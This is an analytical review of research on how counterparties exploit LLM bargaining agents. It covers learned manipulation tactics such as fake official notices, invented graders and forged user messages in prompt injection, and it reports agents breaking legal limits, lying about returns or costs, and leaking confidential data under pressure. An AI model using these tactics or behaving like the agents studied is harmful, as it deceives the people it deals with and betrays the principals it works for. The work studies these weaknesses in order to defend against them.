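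A model's results before the search were a poor guide to its results afterwards. In the auction, Kimi-K2 initially looked like the toughest of the six models, since the unpractised counterparty earned only 4.45 against it. After the search, the counterparty earned 27.35 against Kimi-K2, more than it did against three of the other models. A firm that chose Kimi-K2 for its results against an ordinary rival would therefore have been more exposed to a practised one than if it had chosen any of those three.

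### An average that hides two outcomes

GPT-5.2 appears to be the most robust target in the splitting game. The counterparty averaged 39.1 against it, just below the level at which the target must be losing. The target still averaged −13.1, which is possible because the two averages sum to only 26.0, below that level.

The two averages add up to 40 if every episode ends in a deal, as they do for the other five targets. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, because failed negotiations contributed nothing. With *n* deals in 20 episodes,

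40 × *n* / 20 = 26, so *n* = 13.

GPT-5.2 therefore made a deal in 13 episodes and none in the other seven. Its entire loss came from the 13 deals, at an average of about 20 per deal (13.1 × 20 / 13). The counterparty earned about 60 in each, so it must have kept about 90 of the 100 units. The reported confidence interval of 25.28 to 52.92 fits this explanation, since 13 results near 60 and seven zeros would produce an interval of almost exactly that width.

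GPT-5.2 either made no deal or gave nearly everything away. When it made a deal, it lost more than MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.6 did, although it looks much safer than either when judged by the counterparty's average earnings. Kimi-K2 lost only 2.4 per episode, which made it the safest of the six models by the target's own results, but it ranks second by the counterparty's earnings.

The difference affects what a principal should fix. An agent that always accepts slightly too little may need better judgement about prices. An agent that refuses a third of the time and otherwise accepts a tenth of the total seems able to reject bad offers but can be persuaded to accept them. For such an agent, a report should give the number of deals and the average loss per deal alongside the overall average.

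### How far the numbers can be trusted

Wang and colleagues mislabel the confidence intervals in their tables as intervals for the increase in the counterparty's surplus. Every interval is centred on the average surplus after the search, so it evidently describes that average instead. For GPT-OSS-120B in the splitting game, for example, the increase is 44.5 but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. The error matters most for GPT-5.2 in the same game, where the increase was 18.85. The reported p-value of 0.0057 implies an interval for that increase of roughly 5 to 33, so the counterparty did improve, but the amount is quite uncertain.

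Most of the other increases are too large to be chance. Twenty of them remain significant after a strict correction for making 24 comparisons, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 24. The four exceptions are GPT-5.2 in the splitting game and the auction, Qwen3-32B in the auction, and Kimi-K2 in the joint project.

Some of the p-values are below one in a billion billion, even with only 20 episodes per condition, because the outcomes barely varied. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted 5 units every time. Twenty repetitions show that a particular trick works reliably, but they give little evidence of how bad the worst trick would be. Estimating that would require running the whole search several times for each target, because the search is partly random and another run could find something better or get stuck. Wang and colleagues report one optimised counterparty for each target and game,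 so a difference of a few points between two models could come from a lucky search.

Several choices in the design also limit what the results show:

- GPT-5.2 played the counterparty against every target. This makes the targets comparable, but a stronger model might have found more, and a different one might have ranked the targets differently.
- The costs and values were the same in every episode. The search could therefore find instructions that depend on particular numbers, such as a fake price limit, and these might fail against a seller with other costs.
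- The targets had minimal instructions. These covered the rules, the target's own cost or value and the format for actions, and told the target to maximise its payoff. They also mentioned that it need not reveal private information, but did not warn it about manipulation.
- Wang and colleagues excluded episodes in which either side produced an action that the software could not interpret, and do not report how many there were. If a confusing message sometimes made the target reply with nonsense, the counterparty would have got no deal in practice, so leaving out those episodes would exaggerate its earnings.

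The minimal instructions seem the most important of these for applying the results to a real shop. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, models that had to check their own payoff before each decision rarely accepted a losing price, though nobody had searched for ways to exploit them. Because the experiments differ in both respects, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search and how much from the lack of a payoff check. The results are good evidence that a lightly instructed model can be dangerous to deploy, but weaker evidence about an agent whose developer has taken some care.

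### Counterparties that learn by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning can also produce a learning counterparty. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its replies, instead of its instructions. This can produce behaviour that is hard to bring about with instructions, but it needs more computing power and access to the weights. Bergemann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is harder in negotiation than in mathematics because conversations keep getting longer, the other side's behaviour shifts during training, and the reward has to balance well-formed actions against good deals.

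In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights against a frozen copy of the far larger GPT-OSS-120B. In each of the game's ten rounds, two players divide a set of coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Both then send a message and say how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the software divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Honest players would give all the coins to whoever values them more, and take turns benefiting as the hands change.

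The small model did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. One method was to misstate which hand beats which, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted the false ranking. The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

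GPT-OSS-120B was also the worst performer in all four of Wang and colleagues' games. The two experiments used different games, counterparties and methods of learning, which makes it more likely that the weakness lies in the model rather than in one experiment's design. But Piche and colleagues also trained a counterparty against a frozen agent that answered greed with greed and cooperation with cooperation, and this counterparty learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher payoff. A fixed agent can therefore make exploitation unprofitable for a counterparty that learns.

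*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer with 30 billion weights against a frozen seller built on the same model. The experiment's software stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer could only reduce the seller's share of the gain. In completed deals, that share fell from about 76% before training to 16% after.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, then made them so low that sellers kept refusing and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in training. The seller would have looked firm if the test had stopped during this deadlock. The buyer then raised its offers a little, and lowered them again once it had become more persuasive. By the end, it closed 92% of its negotiations, up from 73% before training, and paid much less.

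In both experiments, the counterparty practises on the target itself. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, studied counterparties that practise on other agents instead. They trained sellers of four sizes against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and then tested them against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The contracts had seven to ten terms, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other, so a skilled seller could in principle gain without hurting the buyer.

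Under the main training setup, most of what the two larger sellers gained came from the buyers. The buyers' loss was 88% of the gain for the seller with 12 billion weights and 93% for the one with 31 billion. These losses were small, about 0.06 and 0.07 on a scale where the buyer's worst contract is 0 and its best is 1. When the learning rate was tripled, so that each training step changed the weights more, the two sellers did about as well, but the buyers lost only about half of what the sellers gained, because the sellers also found contracts that were better for the two sides combined. A seller that seeks only its own profit may therefore take from the buyer or create value, depending on training details that neither its owner nor the buyer would notice from its score.

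The losses are much smaller than those in Wang and colleagues' games, as one would expect if the worst exploits depend on practising with the particular target. But the games, models and scales all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training a counterparty can also show whether a target is improving. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this approach on Solly, an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. A counterparty trained to beat an early version of Solly earned about 1.0 unit per round, but it earned only about 0.25 against later versions. Both figures are lower bounds on what a perfect best response would earn.

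### Exploiting an agent without talking to it

All the counterparties so far could send messages, which leaves open how much of the damage depends on persuasion. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) removed messages and used about the simplest learner possible. Two players choose at the same time. One wins more if the choices match and the other if they differ, so a predictable player will be exploited.

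Call the choices of the first player Top and Bottom and those of the second Left and Right. The second player earns 2 units if the choices differ and 1 if they match, where Top matches Left. If the first player picks Top with probability *q*, the second player earns on average

2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

by always playing Right. In equilibrium *q* is one half, and the second player earns 1.5. Raising the first player's prize for matching on Top should not change *q*, because a first player who favours Top simply becomes easier to predict. Foster raised that prize to eight units, and six models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. A second player who knows this can earn 1.95 to almost 2.0, or 30% to 33% more than in equilibrium.

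To estimate what a counterparty could learn, Foster split each model's replies to a prompt in half, using one half to choose the counterparty's best fixed action and the other to measure what that action earned. When the models could call a random-number generator, the counterparty would still have earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of them, averaged over both roles and all the prizes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The four still exploitable models often didn't use the generator when it mattered, or used it to play the wrong mix.

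These models are newer than those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but they still play predictably. Their losses are moderate because the game's rules limit how much one side can take. Foster calculated what a counterparty could earn from recorded choices, but does not show whether a live opponent would learn to do so. The calculation still matters for auctions and repeated pricing, where an agent's bids may reveal a pattern even if the agent ignores everything the other side writes.

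### What it costs to find an exploit

The amount of practice behind the learned strategies varies enormously between these experiments:

| Experiment | What the counterparty adjusts | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Foster | one fixed action for each prompt | 5 or 20 recorded replies per prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | written instructions | at most 60 variants |
| Piche and colleagues | weights of a 7-billion-weight model | about 3,200 games before it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B |
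| Tabacof and Joglekar | weights of models of four sizes | about 13,300 negotiations each in the main setup |
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* | weights of a 30-billion-weight model | about 30,700 negotiations |

The last three figures are the number of training steps multiplied by the games played in each step. Wang and colleagues do not report how many episodes each variant played. If each played 20, as in their final test, the entire search took at most 1,200 episodes.

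A counterparty needs only modest computing resources to learn to exploit a fixed agent. Each training run by Piche and colleagues took about 56 hours on a single H100, plus about $300 in OpenAI fees when GPT-5 nano was the target. A search over instructions requires no training, only paid access to two models.

Practising on a live agent also costs the counterparty any deals that fail. Suppose a counterparty in the splitting game searches for 1,200 episodes and closes no deals. It gives up about 20 units per episode, the surplus from an even split, or 24,000 in total. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it would then earn an extra 44.5 units per deal and recover the cost after about 540 deals. Against GPT-5.2, it would earn an extra 18.85 units per deal and need about 1,270 deals. This overstates the cost, since many variants would make money during the search. Even so, it suggests that a one-time customer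 has no reason to search, while a supplier with thousands of small transactions might.

A counterparty can avoid most of this cost by practising in private. Wang and colleagues reached all six target models through OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells anyone access to many companies' models. Failed attempts would then cost only the access fees, and the shop would see only the method that worked. But the counterparty would be practising without the shop's own instructions, which may change how the model behaves.

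The evidence is mixed on how well private practice carries over to the real target. The trained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* took 84% of the gain from the seller it had practised on and 41% from GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had never met. An untrained buyer got 24% and 4% against the same two sellers, so more than half of the improvement carried over. Tabacof and Joglekar found a less general skill in one of their smallest sellers, trained at ten times the usual learning rate. It improved mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the models it had practised on, rather than against Claude Sonnet 5. They tested only one buyer from each family, so they could not tell whether the family relationship was the reason. Wang and colleagues tried their optimised instructions only on the target used in the search and on repaired versions of it, so their results do not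 show how well the instructions would work against a stranger's agent built on the same model.

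## How agents fail under strategic pressure

At least some learned attacks work on models they were not developed on. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 try to make another, working as an email assistant, send replies that its user had not authorised. Fixed emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases. Once the attacker could read the assistant's instructions and revise its email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best emails worked unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

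The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so much of the improvement came from tailoring the emails to this assistant, and the rest came from trial and error.

### Failures that fixed tactics miss

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how a counterparty's fixed tactics affect agents in bargaining. Seventeen open models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal, facing each situation seven times, each time against a different tactic. For four of the tactics, the counterparty made the same concessions as a cooperative one and changed only its wording. An instruction hidden in the counterparty's message raised the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its principal by 16 percentage points. False urgency raised that share by 1 point and invented legal or policy limits raised it by 0, neither detectably different from zero.

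*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that frontier models in a simulated market mostly resisted fake endorsements, false claims of popularity and scare stories about competitors. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to businesses that used fake endorsements or false claims of popularity.

These tests could lead a firm to underestimate how much urgency and false authority affect a good model. Both are prominent in the tactics that Wang and colleagues' counterparty learned. In Liu's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B agreed to terms below its principal's limit in 3% of negotiations, but against Wang and colleagues' practised counterparty it accepted 5 units out of 100 every time. Practice is not the only difference between the experiments, because Liu's agents had instructions never to go below a stated figure. But GPT-OSS-120B had split the units about evenly with the same counterparty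 before the search, so practice clearly mattered in that game.

### What the learned tactics act on

Wang and colleagues sorted the counterparty's messages into 21 clusters, which they present game by game. It is more useful to group the tactics by which of the target's beliefs the counterparty tried to change.

| Belief | What the counterparty claims | Could the target check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game | an official notice restricts bids, or the software displays the offer wrongly | yes, from its instructions |
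| The target's own payoff | surplus works differently, or a hidden grader penalises haggling | yes, from its instructions |
| The market | the going rate is low, another supplier is cheaper, time is short | no |
| The counterparty's commitments | it has a fixed budget, or will pay its part later | not before committing itself |

False claims about the rules usually came from an invented official. In the auction, the counterparty posed as a supervisor and said that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid, for an item worth 30. In the joint project, it said that a technical fault meant only the first pledge would be recorded reliably, so the target should pledge nearly everything at once. In the splitting game, it claimed that the display had swapped the two shares and that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. No other cluster in that game has a published example that leaves the target with only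 5 units, so this trick is the most likely explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's result, although Wang and colleagues do not say which message worked on which model.

The counterparty once tried to change the target's view of its own payoff by redefining surplus as 100 minus the share received. Under that formula, a share of 25 gives a surplus of 75, but the true surplus is −5. More often, the counterparty said that an evaluator was scoring the conversation and would reward quick acceptance, which replaced the target's goal of earning money with that of passing a test.

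Claims about the market are closer to everyday haggling. The counterparty opened with a price of about half the seller's cost, mentioned another supplier at that price and said it had to decide that day. An opening price like this is an anchor, meaning that it pulls later figures towards itself. Anchors work on language models even when nobody has optimised them. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and that prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer.

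The counterparty also lied about what it would do. In the auction, it suggested that both sides bid around 15, then bid 20 itself. In the joint project, it claimed it could contribute at most 20, but raised this to 40 when the target held out. A real limit of 20 would have been the kind of commitment that helps a Stackelberg leader, but the target should still have refused, because it would have had to pledge 80 for something worth 70.

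The same reasoning applies to the other losing deals. A target that believes a false claim about the market or the counterparty will make a losing deal only if it also fails to compare the offer with its own cost or value. In the auction, however, the false belief is enough to cause harm, because bidding 3 would be sensible if bids above 3 really were invalid.

### Did the counterparty mainly bargain or inject?

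Wang and colleagues' 21 clusters only partly support their claim that the counterparty relied mainly on bargaining tactics. Four have labels that mention injection, override or hijacking. In three more, the published example orders the target to ignore its other instructions. Several others imitate official notices but don't include such an order. About six contain only ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split, trading small concessions or asking for the other side's lowest price.

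Counting clusters does not show how many different tricks raised the counterparty's earnings, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many messages each cluster contains or how much each earned. They grouped messages by shared vocabulary, so two clusters may contain the same trick in different words. The messages also came from episodes played during the search, which may include variants that earned little. For example, the cluster built around fairness cannot explain any of the increase, because the counterparty already got roughly even splits before the search.

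In the chip negotiation, GPT-OSS-120B sold at 19.74 on average. The examples of plain haggling contain offers from 28 to 55, while those with fake compliance notices or overrides contain offers of 12 or 18. But one message that used only a deadline and a rival supplier contained an offer of 20, so the worst prices did not necessarily require anything resembling an injection. These examples suggest that the counterparty used both haggling and injection, and that false official notices, which fall somewhere between them, probably did much of the harm.

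An agent that resists injection may not resist social engineering, meaning manipulation through a plausible story, and vice versa. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared social engineering with and without an added injection. On one measure of vulnerability, the injection raised GPT-5.4's rate from 18.1% to 68.8%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made the model more cautious. Most models also lost less money with the injection, since it cut short the attacker's planned series of growing requests. A profit-seeking counterparty would learn to leave injections out against a model like Opus 4.6, and a test made up of injections would then miss the approach that works.

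### Should the outcome define an attack?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines an injection by its source (someone other than the user or the AI) and its form (malicious instructions inserted to mislead the model). This definition works as long as malicious instructions look different from normal messages. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

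Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 8,400 emails in pairs. The emails in each pair differed by a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. Two commercial-style detectors tried to identify the emails making this claim and scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Wang and colleagues' definition is based on outcomes, so nobody has to judge wording or infer the opponent's intent. This is an advantage because intent is hard to establish even with access to an agent's reasoning. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined emails between agents running rival simulated vending businesses. Among 131 emails with false factual claims, their main judge found none where the sender's reasoning confirmed an intent to deceive. A definition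 that required proof of intent would therefore have excluded all 131, although the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning and may have missed some cases.

If attacks are defined by outcome, an honest buyer who haggles well counts as an attacker too. Wang and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, since they label one of their clusters "legitimate negotiation" and warn that the clusters are not a list of attacks.

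One alternative is to look for falsehood. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an attack as supplying a false claim that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate. Li and colleagues classify a message by what it does, whether or not it succeeds. They flag false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion, but not ordinary competition such as cutting one's own prices. Their judges differed most in how they interpreted manipulation, which includes misleading statements that nobody can show to be false.

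Four cases from the games show where the definitions part ways:

| Case | Agent's surplus | Worse than no deal? | Worse than against an unpractised opponent? | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest buyer haggles the chip price down to 45 | 5 | no | yes | no |
| A counterparty openly demands 90 of 100, and the agent accepts | −20 | yes | yes | no |
| A fake notice makes the agent bid 1 and lose the auction | 0 | no | yes | yes |
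| A fake deadline hurries the agent into an even split | 20 | no | no | yes |

No column is right for every purpose. A firm testing its own agent should care about the open demand for 90, even though the counterparty did nothing dishonest, because the agent gave up money needlessly. A marketplace deciding whom to ban should care about the fake deadline, even though it did no harm that time. The objection therefore shows that not every profitable opponent is an attacker, but profit is still useful for finding an agent's weaknesses. It is clearer to say the agent failed when it lost value it could have kept, and to reserve "attack" for deception or coercion by the counterparty.

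### Too much trust and too little

An agent that believed nothing would never fall for a fake notice, but it would be useless as a trader. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one test for excessive trust and another in which agents trust too little.

In the lying-source test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it can notice when one scout keeps contradicting the others. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models dropped to 0.62. A strategic liar would be harder to catch, because it could lie only about things no other scout reports on.

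In the "hidden profile" test, four agents choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts the others lack, and these together favour the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other models did so in between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A coin toss would have been right 50% of the time, so the shared facts misled most of these other groups and discussion did not correct them. Distrust is only part of the problem, since some agents may never mention the decisive fact or may drop it once the others agree.

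Anthropic argues that no single setting of trust can fix both faults. More suspicion protects an agent from the lying scout but makes it dismiss the one colleague who knows something important. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof of a similar point. Suppose an agent receives a claim it cannot verify, and the message looks the same whether the claim is true or false. It must then act on the claim with the same probability *p* in both cases:

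chance of falling for a false claim = *p*, and chance of rejecting a true one = 1 − *p*.

The two always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Claudius faced both a true claim, the warning about onion contracts, and a false one, the fake company rule.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, found the same trade-off across models. They tested 13 models that spoke with a counterparty on a principal's behalf. Three models leaked confidential facts in only 3% of conversations but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%. Nine others leaked in 12% and failed in 14%.

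The proof applies only when the claim is impossible to check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it does not show how often this happens. Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests. It could not have done so just by being more or less suspicious, so it was presumably better at using the available evidence. In Wang and colleagues' games, the target could have rejected every false claim about the rules or its own payoff by rereading its instructions, without distrusting anything else. The trade-off applies to claims about the market and the counterparty's plans, which the target could not check.

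### Pressure to harm other people

In the games, the agent's mistakes harm its own principal. Economic pressure can also push an agent to break rules that protect workers, clients or consumers. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a benchmark that measures this. In its 828 cases, an agent invests a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs a delivery platform. The agent can break a numerical legal limit, deceive someone, discriminate or misuse private data.

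Ling and colleagues test the same kinds of decision under three kinds of pressure. The agent has only a performance target, its user asks it to break a rule, or another party, such as a manager, client or counterparty, pushes it to do so. Software checks most actions directly, for example by comparing a wage with the legal minimum, and a language model judges three kinds of violation that depend on wording. The violation rate is the share of actions that break the rule, excluding cases in which the agent did nothing.

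In a second part of the benchmark, the agent works for 30 periods and remembers earlier ones. Its target rises every ten periods, while in a matched control the target stays the same. The "dynamic pressure amplification" coefficient compares the two:

DPA = (1 − violation rate under rising targets) / (1 − violation rate in the control).

A value of 1 means that pressure made no difference. Despite the name, *lower* values mean that pressure did more to increase violations.

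| Model | Violations with only a target (%) | When the user asks (%) | When another party pushes (%) | DPA, portfolio | DPA, wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 0.367 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 30.9 | 26.9 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 0.444 | 0.767 |
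| o3-mini | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 0.356 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9 | 32.7 | 22.7 | 0.344 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 0.333 | 0.778 |

Overall violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Indirect pressure sometimes led to more violations than an explicit request. No model complied when the user asked for a trade above the legal limit on a single holding, but when given only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the limit in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. By contrast, most models paid less than the legal minimum wage when the user asked and rarely did so otherwise.

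Pressure from a counterparty can lead some agents to give false information. In one type of case, the agent is an adviser who must state a product's past return, for instance to a client who has seen a higher figure elsewhere. When another party pushed for a better number, o3-mini gave a false one in 85% of cases, while GPT-5.4 never did. The people applying this pressure followed fixed scripts, so someone who practised might succeed more often.

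No model broke a rule in either control, so DPA here is the share of actions that stayed legal. Its lowest possible value depends on the scenario. The wage target fell below the legal minimum only in the last ten periods, when the target was 2,200 yuan a month and the minimum was 2,320. Qwen3-Max paid illegal wages in all ten, a third of the total, so it scored 0.667. In the portfolio scenario, the target could not be reached legally in 20 periods, so a model that broke the rules in all of them would score 0.333. GPT-5.4 did this, although it had broken the rules in only 0.3% of single portfolio decisions.

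That jump is the most worrying result, because GPT-5.4 would have passed a test of single decisions. But the test that revealed the jump is harsh, because once the target is out of reach, the agent can only miss it or break the rule. Some violation rates also change a lot depending on whether they include cases where the agent took no action. When the user asked for an illegal wage, GLM-5 did nothing in 71% of cases. It broke the rule in 57% of the remaining cases, but its violation rate would be 17% if doing nothing counted as obeying the rule.

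### Why agents give in

Anthropic attributed its vending agent's failures to training that had made the model too eager to help. It adds that models have had little experience of people who want to exploit them. Li and Shi argue more generally that training rewards a model for deferring to whoever is speaking, which in a negotiation is usually the counterparty. These accounts are plausible as background, but they do not explain why the same model splits evenly with one opponent and gives nearly everything to another. Training also does not always make models compliant. In Li and Shi's tests, Qwen3-32B was selective about what it refused, while the later Qwen3.5-27B refused far too much.

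Obedience to official-looking text explains more of what changed during the search, because many of the learned messages imitate notices from an authority. But invented legal limits had no effect in Liu's experiment, so sounding official is evidently not enough. The agent's belief about who wrote the text seems to be what matters. Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection when an email merely claimed that the user had authorised a reply, but when the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email, the model treated it as the user's own instruction.

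The agents may also have suspected that they were in a test. At least six of Wang and colleagues' 21 clusters refer to a benchmark, an evaluation or a grader, and the search found these without any hint. A model that has learned to do well in tests might follow a message that explains how to score. Nobody has varied this factor on its own, so the evidence is circumstantial. If the explanation is right, the experiments may exaggerate the danger to a real shop, because the targets really were in a test, which made the messages' claim half true. A shop's agent would have less reason to believe such a claim, though a fake company rule worked for the Journal's staff.

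Weak tracking of one's own payoff is the best-supported explanation, at least for losing deals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to gain on the issues they valued most. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that bargaining biases persist in frontier models, and cites earlier work in which agents ignored budgets their users had set.

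The experiments with explicit limits support the same conclusion. Losing deals were rare in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, and in Liu's tests 15 of the 17 models went below a written limit in at most 6% of negotiations. The two exceptions were the smallest Qwen models. None of these agents faced a practised counterparty, which might persuade an agent to miscalculate or skip the check. Better arithmetic would not help a bidder that believes a fake notice about which bids are valid, because it would be calculating from the wrong rules.

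## Private information and unequal skill in bargaining

An agent that calculates its payoff correctly and holds no false beliefs can still earn almost nothing if the counterparty knows the worst price the agent will accept. A counterparty can find that price without deception by making offers and seeing which ones the agent accepts. An agent can also lose to a counterparty that has never studied it if the counterparty's model bargains better.

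### How offers reveal a reservation price

Take the trade in which a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the good at 80. Suppose the seller's agent accepts any price of at least *t* and refuses anything lower, and the buyer knows only that *t* lies between 0 and 80. The halving search from the splitting game works here too, and six answers narrow the range to 80 / 2<sup>6</sup> = 1.25. For *t* = 47, with each offer made in a separate negotiation, the search goes like this:

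| Offer | Answer | Remaining range for *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | refused | 40 to 80 |
| 60 | accepted | 40 to 60 |
| 50 | accepted | 40 to 50 |
| 45 | refused | 45 to 50 |
| 47.50 | accepted | 45 to 47.50 |
| 46.25 | refused | 46.25 to 47.50 |

From then on the buyer offers 47.50, at most 1.25 more than it has to pay. The search costs little because the accepted offers are real purchases. They earn the buyer 20 + 30 + 32.50 = 82.50, which is 37.50 less than the 120 it would have earned from six deals at the even price of 60. Each later deal earns 12.50 more than a deal at the even price, so the buyer recovers the 37.50 after three deals.

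LLM replies are partly random, which slows the search somewhat. If one answer in ten is wrong, all six answers are right only 53% of the time. Making each offer three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 84% but requires 12 more negotiations.

The answers can come from separate conversations with different customers. Copies of an agent with the same model and instructions have the same threshold, so six accounts can make one offer each and share the results. To the seller, they would look like six unrelated customers behaving normally. The accounts have to take turns because each offer depends on the previous answer. Six evenly spaced offers sent all at once would only narrow the range to about 11.4, and it would take 63 simultaneous offers to narrow it to 1.25.

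The buyer learns the seller's threshold this way, but the threshold may differ from the seller's cost. A seller with a cost of 40 that refuses anything below 60 reveals only that its threshold is 60. But it also turns away every buyer who values the good at between 40 and 60, even though both sides could have gained from a trade.

Lying about one's cost has the same drawback. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation between Claude Sonnet 5, a seller with a cost of 22.4, and GPT-5.1, a buyer with a value of 26.6. When GPT-5.1 offered 25, Sonnet calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, but told GPT-5.1 that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 concluded that the cost was probably a little above 25 and made a last offer of 26. Sonnet refused that too, again citing its cost. The lie had raised the offer, but Sonnet gave up a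 profit of 3.6 by refusing it.

### Why some good trades have to fail

Better bargaining cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose that a buyer's value and a seller's cost are independent random amounts, that each party knows only its own, and that the possible ranges overlap, so trade sometimes makes sense and sometimes doesn't. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the parties' messages and bids into an allocation and payments. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no mechanism has an equilibrium with all three of these properties:

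- The good changes hands whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never otherwise.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value or cost.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put money in.

The theorem also covers free conversation, since a chat that ends in binding offers is a mechanism too.

A mechanism that always trades when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost needs a subsidy to keep both sides honest. Suppose the value and the cost can each lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A buyer will want to understate its value if doing so lowers the price. The mechanism can prevent this by charging the buyer only the seller's reported cost, so that the buyer's own report never affects the price it pays. Similarly, it can keep the seller honest by paying it the buyer's full reported value. With a value of 80 and a cost of 40, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives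 80, so an outside party must supply the other 40. Entry fees cannot cover the gap, because a buyer with a value near zero expects to gain almost nothing and would not pay one. Any other mechanism that trades in all the same cases needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

Without a subsidy, buyers and sellers shade their offers and some good trades fail. The standard example is a split-the-difference auction, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. When the value *v* and the cost *c* are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, one equilibrium is

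bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's side, note that these asks spread evenly upwards from 1/4. A buyer who bids *b* therefore trades with a probability proportional to *b* − 1/4, and when it trades it pays (3*b* + 1/4)/4 on average. It does best by maximising

(*b* − 1/4) × (*v* − (3*b* + 1/4)/4),

and the maximum is at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's side works the same way.

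The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. Writing *x* for *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *x* between 0 and 1, the share of the possible gains that the parties realise is

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* / ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = (9/64) / (1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%.

Of the pairs that could gain from trading, 44% fail to trade. These pairs have the least to gain, so only 16% of the total potential gain is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism does better on average in this example without a subsidy.

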